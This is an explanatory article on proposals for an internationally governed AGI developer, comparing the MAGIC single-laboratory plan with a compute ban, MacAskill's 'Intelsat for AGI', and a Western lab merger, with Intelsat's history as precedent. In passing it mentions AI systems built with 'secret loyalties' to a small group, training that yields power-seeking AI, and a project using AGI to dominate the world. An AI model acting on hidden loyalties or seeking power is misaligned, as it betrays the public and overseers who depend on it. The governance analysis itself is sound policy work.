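# Proposals for a multinational AGI consortium

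## What an international AGI developer is, and how it differs from merging Western labs

A multinational AGI consortium is a proposed organisation in which several governments would jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all economically useful cognitive work at least as well as people. No such organisation exists. Private companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, build today's most capable models, and governments mainly regulate them and buy from them. Supporters of a consortium want governments to own the developer, or at least to sit on its board. They worry that once AGI exists and AI systems do AI research themselves, progress could become very rapid (an "intelligence explosion") and lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Whoever controlled the first such system might be able to dictate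 terms to everyone else, so companies and states that expect this have a reason to race for it and skimp on safety.

The idea has a precedent in nuclear policy. In 1946 American officials drew up the Acheson-Lilienthal and Baruch Plans, which would have given one international authority control over the dangerous parts of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) place proposals for an international AI monopoly in the same tradition and expect them to meet some of the same obstacles.

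Two proposals are detailed. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single laboratory and a worldwide ban on comparable work elsewhere. The philosopher William MacAskill proposed an "Intelsat for AGI" in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published by the research group Forethought. He borrowed the name from the intergovernmental body that built the first global network of communications satellites. In *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), Forethought describes most of this work as closer to work in progress than to its usual publications, and says it does not currently plan to pursue this line of research. MacAskill is sure that many of his specifics are wrong.

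### A developer, not a regulator

MacAskill defines an international AGI project as one in which the governments of multiple countries sponsor and "meaningfully" oversee the development of AGI and, from there, superintelligence. He counts a system as AGI only if it can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than the relevant humans, at any level of expertise.

An international AGI developer differs from most proposals in AI governance because it would build AI itself. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) lists developing frontier AI (models at or near the highest capability of the day) as a separate function from setting safety standards, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips. A regulator performs some of those other functions but doesn't train models. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield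 (2025) makes the same distinction, assigning inspection to an international agency and the training of frontier models to a separate US-led project with allies. A research network is looser still, since its members share findings or equipment and remain free to build what they like at home.

A national project is harder to distinguish from an international developer, because it can take foreign money, chips and staff. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open research question whether a US national project should stay purely domestic or include other countries. A reasonable test is whether any foreign government can block a decision. If none can, the project is still national and its foreign participants are only suppliers.

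Three older institutions supply most of the analogies.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, lets countries share machines that few could afford alone, such as the Large Hadron Collider. Belfield thinks it is a poor template for AI because rivals can work together on physics that has little military use, but a frontier model is a strategic asset that one partner might steal from another.

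The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities. A UN conference approved its statute in 1956 (*International Agreements on AI Safety*, 2025), and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 strengthened its role (*The Open-Weight Paradox*, 2026). Critics of an "IAEA for AI" object that the agency has had trouble enforcing its own rules and that software is harder to monitor than uranium. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) collects these objections, along with several proposals to combine functions of the IAEA, CERN and other bodies.

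The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. It employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and Belfield notes that some of its money was in a trust account hidden from the Cabinet, the Vice President and Congress. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a similar programme to race to AGI.

### The Western merger

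The nearest alternative to an international developer is a Western merger, which would combine the leading US and allied AI companies into one project without giving any government outside the West a share of control. The fullest analysis is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson. They use "centralising" to mean either merging all the existing projects or shutting down all but the leader, so that only one organisation does pre-training, the expensive first stage of building a model. Either route would need heavy involvement by the US government and might amount to nationalisation. They mostly equate "Western" with American because they expect no plausible developer outside the United States and China.

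| | Western merger | "Intelsat for AGI" | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it | The merged companies or, in effect, the US government | Member states and investors, with the United States holding 52% | The states that sign its treaty |
| Who can veto | The US government | On major decisions, the United States alone or any four of nine founders | The proposal contains no voting rule |
| What outsiders may do | Build their own AGI, if they can | Use AI freely, but lose AI-related trade if they train frontier models | Build narrow AI, but train nothing above a set amount of computation |
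| What outsiders receive | Whatever services the project chooses to sell | Cheap restricted access, some equity and pledges to respect their sovereignty | A standing offer to join and share the benefits |
| Is China inside? | No | Not as a founder, though it may join | Yes, if it agrees |

Davidson and Hadshar first consider racing among Western companies. A merger would remove the companies' reason to race each other, but it might not reduce racing much more than regulation could. Teams within one project can still compete. Rivalry between companies also has some benefits, since they scrutinise competitors' systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

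A critic in the forum discussion under their essay thought this missed the main point. He compared each AGI project to a draw from an urn that holds aligned systems, which do what their developers intend, and misaligned ones. If a single misaligned system can cause a catastrophe, the world should draw as seldom as possible, whether or not anyone is in a hurry. The defender of several projects replied that one good laboratory may save the rest, for instance by producing hard evidence that standard training methods lead to power-seeking AI, or by finding a fix and sharing it. The critic doubted that companies would give competitors methods that valuable. Neither side had data, but the defender conceded that the balance could easily tip toward fewer projects once AI is strong enough to design world-ending weapons, which is the period that worries advocates of a consortium.

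The essay leaves open whether merging Western labs would help or hurt the United States in a race with China. A larger American lead would let the United States slow down more safely in the dangerous period between human-level AI and superintelligence, and pooling all Western computing power should enlarge that lead. But China might centralise too, and might do it more efficiently. It might also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. The merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive than the companies it replaced. And if Washington had justified the merger by the need to beat China, a president would find it awkward to pause later, however large the lead.

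Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, but that it may feel compelled to if the American story of a race takes hold. Merging Western labs would very publicly reinforce that story, which is some reason to weigh the Chinese response heavily.

A single project has both advantages and drawbacks for security, too. The main thing to protect is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and closer access to government expertise. But it would also be a more tempting target, and spies might go after it earlier, before its defences are ready. It might also employ more people than the separate laboratories did, and every employee is a possible source of leaks. In the forum discussion, one author gave a toy case in which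 three laboratories with 100 staff each become, after a national push, one project with 1,000.

The critic who brought up the urn also argued that splitting a project could make theft more likely. If an attack on a single central project succeeds half the time, and the same attackers split across three companies succeed only a third of the time at each, the chance that at least one attack works is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. He admitted that he had made the numbers up, and the calculation also assumes that the three attempts are independent. Another commenter argued that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them. One of the essay's authors replied that the comparison matters less than whether several projects can be secure enough, and expected the US government to manage a high standard of security for two to five of them. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that a merger would probably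 keep the weights from more of the weaker thieves but may do little to stop China, which is among the most capable and would have the most reason to try.

### Concentration of power

They are less torn about how merging Western labs would affect the balance of power. With no competing Western project, fewer people would have both the skill and the incentive to expose wrongdoing, so it would be easier to build in "secret loyalties", hidden biases in an AI system towards its developers or some small group. The merged project would also face less commercial pressure to sell its best systems widely and cheaply, which would leave everyone else weaker relative to it. And it would be closer to the US government than any of several companies could be, because the President's attention is limited. All of this raises the risk of a coup and, at the extreme, of a permanent dictatorship.

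A good charter could help, for example by letting many companies adapt and resell the project's models, or by barring the project from political lobbying. But Davidson and Hadshar had seen no plan that looked nearly robust enough. They say such plans tend to be weak because a monopoly shares its technology only because a policy requires it, and a policy is easier to reverse than the competitive pressure that makes other companies share theirs to keep customers.

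They therefore conclude that centralising is probably harmful on balance because it concentrates power, though they are more confident that nobody should be confident about this. They list several ways they could be wrong. I would guess that the most important, for them and for many readers, is the relative size of the risks. They put the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many researchers do, and they had not modelled the trade-off between that risk and concentrated power. Someone who starts at 50% could accept every mechanism they describe and still want the merger.

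### Whether more governments would help

Hadshar returned to the problem with MacAskill in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), which is about what follows if the first AGI project ends up ruling everyone. They argue that, if developers can align AGI at all, the first project to build it must decide whose instructions and what principles it will follow. The obvious choice is to give the project's own governing board the last word, which puts the board in control of the AGI and any systems the AGI goes on to build. If a large enough intelligence explosion follows, the project gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead sufficient for complete world domination. It could automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other militaries without bloodshed and sabotage any rival. Whether to hand power back would be the project's own choice, and its board would be a de facto world government,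 whatever the founders intended.

This argument depends on how fast, sustained and concentrated the intelligence explosion is, and MacAskill and Hadshar say only that current evidence cannot rule out the extreme case. If that case is a live possibility, they argue, the worst outcome to guard against is autocracy, and the best protection is to put several democracies in charge, each able to oppose a member that turns authoritarian. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026), the forum copy of the same note, illustrates this with rough numbers. If a democratic leader has a 20% chance of authoritarian impulses at any given time, and n leaders must conspire to capture the project, the chance that all of them have such impulses is 0.2ⁿ, or 20% for one leader, 4% for two and 0.16% for four.

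The model is admittedly very simple, and it has two weaknesses. The first is that it treats the leaders as independent. Ebenezer Dukakis, a commenter on the forum, pointed out that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their own compatriots, so elections in the member states could turn into one global contest with a single point of failure. If one movement won everywhere, the figure would stay at 20% however many countries belonged. The second is that n is the number of leaders who must conspire, not the number of members. Under "Intelsat for AGI", the United States can carry most decisions alone, so n is one for those. It rises to six of the nine founders only for major decisions, such as what values to train into the AI or whether to release its weights. Those are the right decisions to protect, but the protection lasts only as long as the United States obeys the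 rules.

The note's other recommendations follow from the same fear. The arrangement should be interim, with a binding date for renegotiation, because designing a world government is very hard and people may do it better with AGI's help. Each country's number of votes should be fixed in advance, because a country that could create digital citizens might otherwise create enough of them to win a majority. Votes should also be weighted, or small states would have far more power per person than large ones. Outsiders should receive major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty, because a state that expects foreign rule may steal the model weights or bomb the data centres to prevent it.

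More controversially, MacAskill and Hadshar prefer a club of democracies to a global democracy. They reason that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while expanding from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more. They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. The argument about orders of magnitude concerns diversity of opinion, and it does less to justify the club's authority to people in places like Lagos or Jakarta.

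Forethought's note argues only that the world-government scenario makes these features more desirable than they would otherwise be, not that they are desirable all things considered. A footnote gives examples of what the argument leaves out: governments face fewer checks than companies and may handle misaligned AI less competently.

Each step from a private company to a government project to a consortium adds checks inside the project but removes some from outside. The authors themselves consider a private company the least likely developer to become a world government, because its home government can watch it and seize it. A single government's project escapes that check, though other countries can still threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment. A consortium escapes more of those threats too, because it has more hard power, may contain the whole chip supply chain and leaves fewer adversaries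 outside. It is therefore less likely to fall to one autocrat, but harder to stop if it does.

Adding more governments would fix some of the faults that Davidson and Hadshar found in a merger, but not others. It would make the project less dependent on one President. It would also put people inside the project who have a motive to expose abuse, though this helps only if their governments have engineers who can detect it. Adding governments would not by itself replace the competition that spreads access to the technology, so access would depend on treaty promises. It would also remain nearly as unclear what would stop a hugely powerful project from ignoring its charter. Belfield is more hopeful. He compares private, national and US-led allied projects on seven properties. In his judgement, the allied project ranks best on five, including safety and resistance to misuse, partly because it would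 have several decision-makers, but worst on feasibility. MacAskill tentatively favours an international project, but concentration of power is still among his main hesitations when he compares it with well-regulated private development.

The designs also differ in how far they depart from a Western merger. "Intelsat for AGI" has only US-aligned founders, so nearly all the doubts about provoking China apply to it too. MAGIC seeks to include both the United States and China, and would end the race between them if both joined and kept their commitments. In the forum discussion of Davidson and Hadshar's essay, one participant thought the case for such a global project was probably stronger than the case for a merger, because the US government can regulate a race among American companies but nobody can regulate one between the two countries. The same participant acknowledged that a global project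 would lose most of the security benefit, and another expected spies to pass everything the shared lab learned to secret national labs.

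## MAGIC: one laboratory and a ban on all others

Hausenloy and colleagues published their proposal in October 2023, a few weeks before Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit. Many safety plans of that year relied on testing a finished model, which they thought was too late. A model can gain abilities quickly while it trains, its developers cannot read its internal workings, and some abilities come to light only after millions of people have used it. Governments do not wait to examine a finished biological weapon before regulating its development. They argued that supervisors must likewise be present during training, with the power to abort the run. They concluded that this requires restricting all dangerous development to one facility and banning it everywhere else.

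The last step is the weakest, because inspectors could in principle oversee training at several laboratories. The argument from timing does not by itself show that there should be only one, so the case also depends on competition. Hausenloy and colleagues expect safer designs to carry a "safety tax", a loss of ability or speed, and they concede that none of the designs they have in mind could compete with an ordinary model trained on more computing power. A laboratory that accepted this loss while its rivals did not would fall behind and become irrelevant, and the ban is largely meant to prevent that.

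### How the ban would work

MAGIC's ban would limit the computation used to train a model, which officials can measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. The authors suggest a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. They prefer limiting computation to limiting data or algorithms because every kind of AI needs computation, and it runs on physical chips that governments can find and count.

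The proposal also includes a version with two limits. Above a lower "Frontier Threshold", a developer would face reporting duties, closer monitoring and regular audits by its own government. Above a higher "Horizon Threshold", training would be illegal by default.

Member states would order cloud companies, which rent computing power to most AI developers, to refuse any training run above the limit. The authors think this would require no new domestic monitoring, since the providers already track what their customers use. That reasoning doesn't cover Google and Meta, which own their data centres and have no outside provider to refuse them, so the duty would have to fall on data centres generally. Members would then verify one another's enforcement, perhaps by inspecting hardware.

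Over the longer run, members would have to control access to advanced AI chips. In 2023 almost anyone could buy them, and nobody tracked them after the sale. Hausenloy and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could gather enough chips to train a leading model. They expected that number to grow as chips became cheaper. Members would therefore keep a directory of chips and stop exporting chips, blueprints and chipmaking equipment to any state that stayed out or broke the rules.

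### Inside the laboratory

MAGIC's researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, and rework the design until they had an equally capable model that was provably safe. They would build stronger models only after that, and slowly. If they could not prove safety, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The first products would be narrow scientific systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. General systems that could automate much of the economy would come later.

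The MAGIC paper acknowledges that there is little evidence this can work. It cites "cognitive emulations", systems that imitate human steps of reasoning and so have predictable limits, and notes that humans are human-level systems that do not each cause extinction. That shows at most that safe general intelligence is possible, not that anyone can build it on purpose. Success would also create a hazard, because if MAGIC learned to get the same ability out of a smaller black box, anyone who obtained the method could apply it to a larger one.

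MAGIC has no rule for deciding when safety has been proved. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines the same problem in treaties that cap computation. A condition such as expert agreement that alignment works is tied to the real danger, but signatories can argue endlessly about whether experts agree. A fixed expiry date is easy to check but has no connection to the danger. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed contains specific criteria for ending it altogether. He recommends a fixed period and a new organisation, founded at the start, to set the conditions for relaxing the cap at the end. Campaigners for a full ban doubt that people would obey any stop rule. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, predicts that a team that had aborted three times would press "go"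 on the fourth attempt to avoid the embarrassment.

The site would be among the most secure on Earth. Its computers would have no connection to the internet. Staff would work in separate compartments, accept background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", and risk prison for disclosing secrets. Non-compete clauses would keep them from similar work after they left. The paper suggests a neutral country such as Singapore, which has good relations with both Washington and Beijing. It concedes that a single closed centre would probably make slower progress on safety than many independent groups, and it allows for a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories instead, though this would be less secure.

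Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that inclusion conflicts with security, since each additional nationality on the staff creates another way for secrets to leak. As a compromise, they would let any state join the ban but restrict access to the research. Ordinary members would receive discoveries, which cost almost nothing to copy, and later a share of the profits, though the proposal contains no formula for the shares. A small state would be giving up the right to build advanced AI in exchange for a promise from an institution whose work it could not inspect.

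### A CERN joined to an IAEA

MAGIC takes its pooled laboratory from CERN and its enforcement from the IAEA. Each half depends on the other, but the laboratory's dependence on the ban is much stronger. Without a ban, the laboratory would be one more competitor, handicapped by its own caution, and could hardly survive. Without a laboratory, nobody would have permission to study the strongest systems under supervision, and governments would get no shared product in return for what they gave up. The ban might hold anyway, because researchers can do a good deal of safety work on models below the limit and companies could still sell narrow AI.

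*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs et al., 2024) proposes nearly the same combination. It would allow very high-risk AI only in an international joint laboratory and prohibit extreme-risk AI until adequate safety measures exist. But it gives monitoring to a separate agency and political decisions to a council.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has also spoken of pairing the two models. In October 2023 he told *The Guardian* that he would love to see a CERN for AI safety, as IBTimes UK reported in *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*, and added that an equivalent of the IAEA might one day audit AI systems. By 2025 he was describing a CERN for AGI itself, alongside an IAEA-like institute to watch for unsafe projects. His inspectors would deal with dangerous projects, and companies such as his own could presumably keep working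 alongside the joint centre. MAGIC, by contrast, would ban every rival above the limit, however careful, and Google DeepMind would be among the first to close its frontier work.

Hassabis's 2026 plan is even further from a monopoly. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he wants an American body, funded by industry and answerable to the US government, that would screen the most advanced models and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown. He hopes it would lead to shared international standards, though ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* questions why China would heed it. Hassabis has said that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West is no use unless the rest of the world accepts at least some minimum standards.

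### What 10²⁴ FLOP would have banned

The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, released in July 2025. Developers of the leading 2026 models seldom publish their training compute. The table compares these estimates with some legal limits that *International Agreements on AI Safety* collects, including the one in a draft treaty by Miotti and Wasil (2023), *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. The last column shows how long 1,000 Nvidia H100s, the standard AI chip of 2023, would take to do each amount of computation at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip.

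| Training computation (FLOP) | What it marks | Time on 1,000 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Threshold in Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty | 42 minutes |
| 3 × 10²³ | GPT-3 (2020) | 9 days |
| 10²⁴ | MAGIC's limit | 1 month |
| 3 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3 months |
| 10²⁵ | "Systemic risk" under the EU's AI Act | 9½ months |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4 (2023) | 19 months |
| 10²⁶ | Reporting duty in a 2023 US order, since revoked | 8 years |
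| 5 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4 (2025) | 40 years |

GPT-4 used about 20 times the training compute that MAGIC would allow, and Grok 4 about 500 times. GPT-3 used about a third of the limit. The rule would therefore have pushed permitted training back from where the industry stood in 2023 to somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-4, or "around the size of ChatGPT", as Miotti (2025) describes it in *Taking control*. Because the ban covers training, people could have gone on using GPT-4, but no company could lawfully have trained a successor. Miotti is right that the vast majority of AI projects need far less than 10²⁴ FLOP, but this is less reassuring when applied to the products that people have heard of.

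The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, has proposed a treaty with the same limit. The draft agreement described in MIRI's *Summary* prohibits any training above 10²⁴ FLOP and adds monitoring from 10²² FLOP. Its rules apply to clusters larger than 16 H100s. At the speed assumed in the table, 16 chips would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

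A fixed limit on computation restricts AI less as methods improve. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported that it trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of text), with 37 billion parameters active at a time. The usual rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token, which gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about a sixth of the computation used for GPT-4, yet DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later, beat the original GPT-4 on most tests. At the same pace, a model of GPT-4's ability would have fitted under MAGIC's limit by early 2026. The ban might have slowed that progress, since companies discover many of their better methods by running large experiments. But Finke assumes that a cap on computation would not pause AI at all, because better data and algorithms would keep improving models beneath it. Developers can also improve a finished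 model by training it further or letting it compute for longer on each answer, and experts disagree about whether a threshold should count either.

Hausenloy and colleagues reply that MAGIC should lower the limit over time, and that a monitoring agency should make sure developers use the best available safety techniques. Miotti and Wasil's draft has signatories meet at least once a year to review the limit, while other researchers want a revision every couple of months. Lowering the limit keeps the rule meaningful but makes it harder to enforce. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, ten years of matching cuts would take the limit from 10²⁴ to about 10²¹ FLOP, which a single H100 chip can reach in a month. A government can watch a few dozen data centres but cannot easily watch every such chip. The plan therefore gains time, and whether it gains enough depends on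 how soon MAGIC's researchers could make a safe system.

### From a joint laboratory to a prohibition

Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not address whether governments would agree to the plan. They imagine that the United States and a few other countries would first impose bans at home, and that a treaty would build on those. Their main precedent is the Montreal Protocol, under which the world phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But industry could switch to other chemicals, while MAGIC would have to invent its safe substitute after the ban had begun. Belfield calls a joint US-Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable, and thinks the American-led programme to build the F-35 fighter is a better model than CERN.

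*Taking control*, which Miotti first posted with Akash Wasil in October 2023 and aimed at the British summit, gave MAGIC more power. The laboratory would now set and revise the limits, certify national regulators and maintain a "kill switch" for quickly halting a training run or withdrawing a deployed model. Regulators would hold drills, such as taking ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. Companies could still train models between a lower "danger threshold" and the full ban, but only with affirmative evidence of safety. Miotti concedes that experts do not know how to produce such evidence, so this middle tier might have been a ban as well.

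This version also has a conflict of interest, because an organisation that builds AI would decide how much its potential rivals may build. The division of labour proposed by Cass-Beggs and colleagues would reduce this conflict. The schedule was also ambitious. Most major AI powers were to sign a treaty within 12 months of the summit, but they did not.

*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, puts prevention first. New national laws and institutions would keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. International institutions would then keep the arrangement from collapsing, and humanity would lay the scientific foundations for "transformative AI under human control" only after that. The plan retains a joint research body, GUARD. One reader took the core idea to be a Manhattan Project for intelligence with a ban on competitors, and suggested that GUARD sell shares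 and subscriptions to win over industry. Another thought the plan's main weakness was that monitoring large data centres does not easily stop algorithms from improving.

The plan also forbids AI systems from improving other AI systems. When a reader called this too onerous, the authors answered that it covers only "found systems", which are produced by mathematical optimisation rather than by human programmers. The reader pointed out that this category includes ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system.

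By 2026 Miotti was no longer publicly arguing for the laboratory. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) calls an international prohibition "the only solution". It keeps the enforcement methods from his earlier papers, including export controls, sanctions and the narrow supply chain for chips, and adds satellite images of data centres. Miotti also acknowledges the risk that within a few years superintelligence might need so few resources that nobody could monitor the work. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), published that September, repeats the demand and urges governments not to wait for another warning shot.

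Legislators had begun to take up the idea, with bills for a ban in both the United States and Britain (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). More than 70 members of the British Parliament asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the British bill, but his government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

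Miotti's prohibition would rule out a consortium that builds superintelligence in the near future. He argues that it is in no country's interest for anyone, itself included, to develop superintelligence, and that no technical means of controlling it is in sight. Both reasons apply as much to a joint laboratory as to a company. A joint developer of weaker AI would remain legal, but so would its private competitors, so it would lose the monopoly that was supposed to let it go slowly. The two positions are similar in the short run, because MAGIC would also have to stop if it could not prove its systems safe. If someone later claimed to have that proof, MAGIC would have a staffed laboratory ready to act on it, whereas under the prohibition governments would first have to agree to change the law.

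## The Intelsat model: shared ownership under American leadership

Hausenloy and colleagues left open whether governments would accept MAGIC. MacAskill starts from that question in "Intelsat for AGI" and assumes that no such project will happen unless the United States wants it. Forethought describes the core idea as giving other countries real influence over a few decisions while the United States runs the project from day to day. The precedent is Intelsat as it operated from 1964 to 2001.

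### How Intelsat worked

In April 1961, two days after the Soviet Union put the first man in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how to win the space race. Lyndon Johnson's report recommended a moon landing and a global satellite communications system. Satellites seemed likely to bring a quicker victory because the United States already led in that technology. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by MacAskill and Hadshar, also describes a domestic motive. AT&T, which handled almost all international calls from America, wanted to build its own network. Its design needed expensive ground stations, and most of its traffic was with Europe, so officials expected the company to neglect the poor countries they hoped to win over from Moscow.

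The Communications Satellite Act of 1962 provided for a company, COMSAT, to set up a global system together with other countries. According to COMSAT (1978), the company was formed as a privately owned corporation in February 1963. Telephone and other communications carriers held half the shares and the general public held the other half. The President appointed three of the fifteen directors.

In August 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries set up Intelsat under interim agreements. Members owned the satellites in proportion to what they paid. COMSAT managed the system for a committee of members and held the American votes on that committee. It hired other companies to develop the technology and had to buy the best equipment at the best price, spreading contracts among member countries only when bids were comparable. Members could use the resulting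 inventions in the shared system without paying royalties. Rockets were a sensitive exception because a rocket that can launch a satellite can also launch a nuclear warhead.

Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965. It reached every continent in 1969, later than the agreement's target of late 1967 but in time to broadcast the moon landing.

Each member had as many votes as its percentage share of the costs. The committee tried to act unanimously. If it failed, a simple majority, which the United States held alone, could settle most matters. Fourteen listed matters, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, required the American votes plus at least 12.5 more. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 between them, so the United States needed some European support. If the committee had still not agreed after 60 days, the requirement fell from 12.5 to 8.5 for some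 decisions about the first satellites, so Europe could delay those decisions but not block them. The three countries' votes matched the lower requirement only at the beginning, because new members diluted everyone's share while the 8.5 stayed fixed.

MacAskill and Hadshar put the initial American share at 60.1% and say it could never fall below 50.5%. These figures are inconsistent, because newcomers could take up to 17% of the votes, shrinking the original members' shares in proportion. That would have cut a 60.1% share to 49.9%, below a majority. The annex to the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives the United States 61.0%, which would have shrunk to 50.6%. The other 18 shares in the annex add up to 39%, so 61.0% must be correct.

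In return for these terms, Washington had promised to negotiate permanent ones later, when it expected to be in a weaker position. The target date for the new terms was January 1970, but they took effect in February 1973, according to the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981). The old rules applied until then, so the Americans lost nothing from the delay. The new terms tied each member's vote to its use of the satellites but capped the American vote at 40%. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) adds that the new board generally needed two thirds of the vote for substantive decisions. COMSAT handed over management by 1979.

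Intelsat then faced competition from national and regional satellites, and later from fibre-optic cables. The end of the Cold War also removed much of Washington's reason to support it, and its members privatised it in 2001. The intergovernmental body, now called ITSO, has 149 member states and oversees the private company.

### Why a leading power might share control

The United States could have built the Intelsat network alone. COMSAT raised $200 million by selling shares, and had ordered the first satellite before any partner signed. Washington chose to share the network without much foreign pressure, and before it had a serious plan for how sharing would work. Forethought's report concludes that a leading power may gain by sharing control. A network imposed by America would have been poor propaganda, and foreign governments had to permit the ground stations anyway. The United States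 also kept control of the early choices it cared about most, and used that control to put the satellites in geostationary orbit, which suited poorer countries and the American military. The allies gained access to the technology and a say in running the network.

Intelsat is good evidence that the United States can accept weighted voting, but weaker evidence that it would share control of AGI. In the 1960s the United States shared control of Intelsat to win goodwill. It gave up little by letting Britain or Japan vote on a satellite budget, because nobody could use Intelsat to dominate the other members. In an AGI consortium, the allies would be asking for a share of the power that makes the technology worth having.

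MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge several differences between Intelsat and an AGI project. They put the market for satellite communications at about $23 billion and the market for AI at over $600 billion, and AGI could by definition do every kind of work. A small share might therefore be enough to persuade an ally to join, but a country left with nothing would have much more to fear.

Governments developed much of the early satellite technology, but private companies build today's leading AI and own nearly all the chips, so a joint project would have to hire expertise quickly. The United States also depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites. When Intelsat was founded in 1964, no other Western country could put a satellite into orbit, and from 1965 the United States banned launches of non-Intelsat communications satellites from its territory. Advanced AI chips, by contrast,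 depend on ASML in the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print them, and on TSMC in Taiwan, which manufactures them. This dependence gives allies more bargaining power and the United States more reason to share, though negotiations could take longer.

AGI's military value is probably the difference that most weakens the comparison with Intelsat. AGI could be used for espionage, cyberattack, drones and weapons research, and American law already restricts the export of such technology. MacAskill and Hadshar reply that a small group of trusted allies could still share it. But Intelsat managed the problem mostly by keeping military technology out. Its members did not share launcher inventions, and their armed forces built separate satellites for secret traffic. An AGI consortium could not do the same, because a single system would do essentially all cognitive work, including military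 work.

### MacAskill's design

The 2025 report left the details of an AGI version to others, and MacAskill proposed his own in January 2026. His nine founders are the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries important to chipmaking: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. He leaves out Taiwan so that China is more likely to join, though both could buy in later. He concedes that the group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get some international control.

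| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries "in good standing" | 10% | Unclear |
| Other states, companies and individuals | 23%, for sale in stages | States only |

The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and would own the models they built. It would also pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. MAGIC was meant to go slowly from the start, whereas MacAskill would accept an earlier AGI in exchange for a lead big enough to let the project pause at the dangerous moments. He wants to begin fairly soon, because on current trends the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and governments may be unwilling to spend more than that on one project. If the founders then failed to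 use their lead to slow down, the project would only have sped AI up.

Members would need the project's approval to train any model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP. This limit is a thousand times MAGIC's and about twice Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4, so it would not have applied to the leading models of mid-2025. The project could change the limit as methods improve.

Countries outside the project would be in good standing if they kept to the same limit and did not attack members. They would get trade, cheap access to AI, pledges about their sovereignty and shares of the 10% reserve, half of it divided equally among countries and half by population. If all 193 members of the United Nations qualified, the first half would give each about 0.026% of the equity. India, with roughly 18% of the world's people, would get another 0.9% from the second half. These shares could be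 worth a great deal if AGI did most of the world's work and the project paid out.

Forethought's proposal gives the United States several reasons to join. Partners would share the cost, foreign researchers would be more willing to take part, and American buyers would get priority for chips. The allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, sell them to China or start an "Airbus for AGI", named after the European company set up to compete with Boeing. MacAskill wants them to form a coalition before they approach Washington. The Europeans did this in the 1960s, although they could not credibly threaten to build a rival system.

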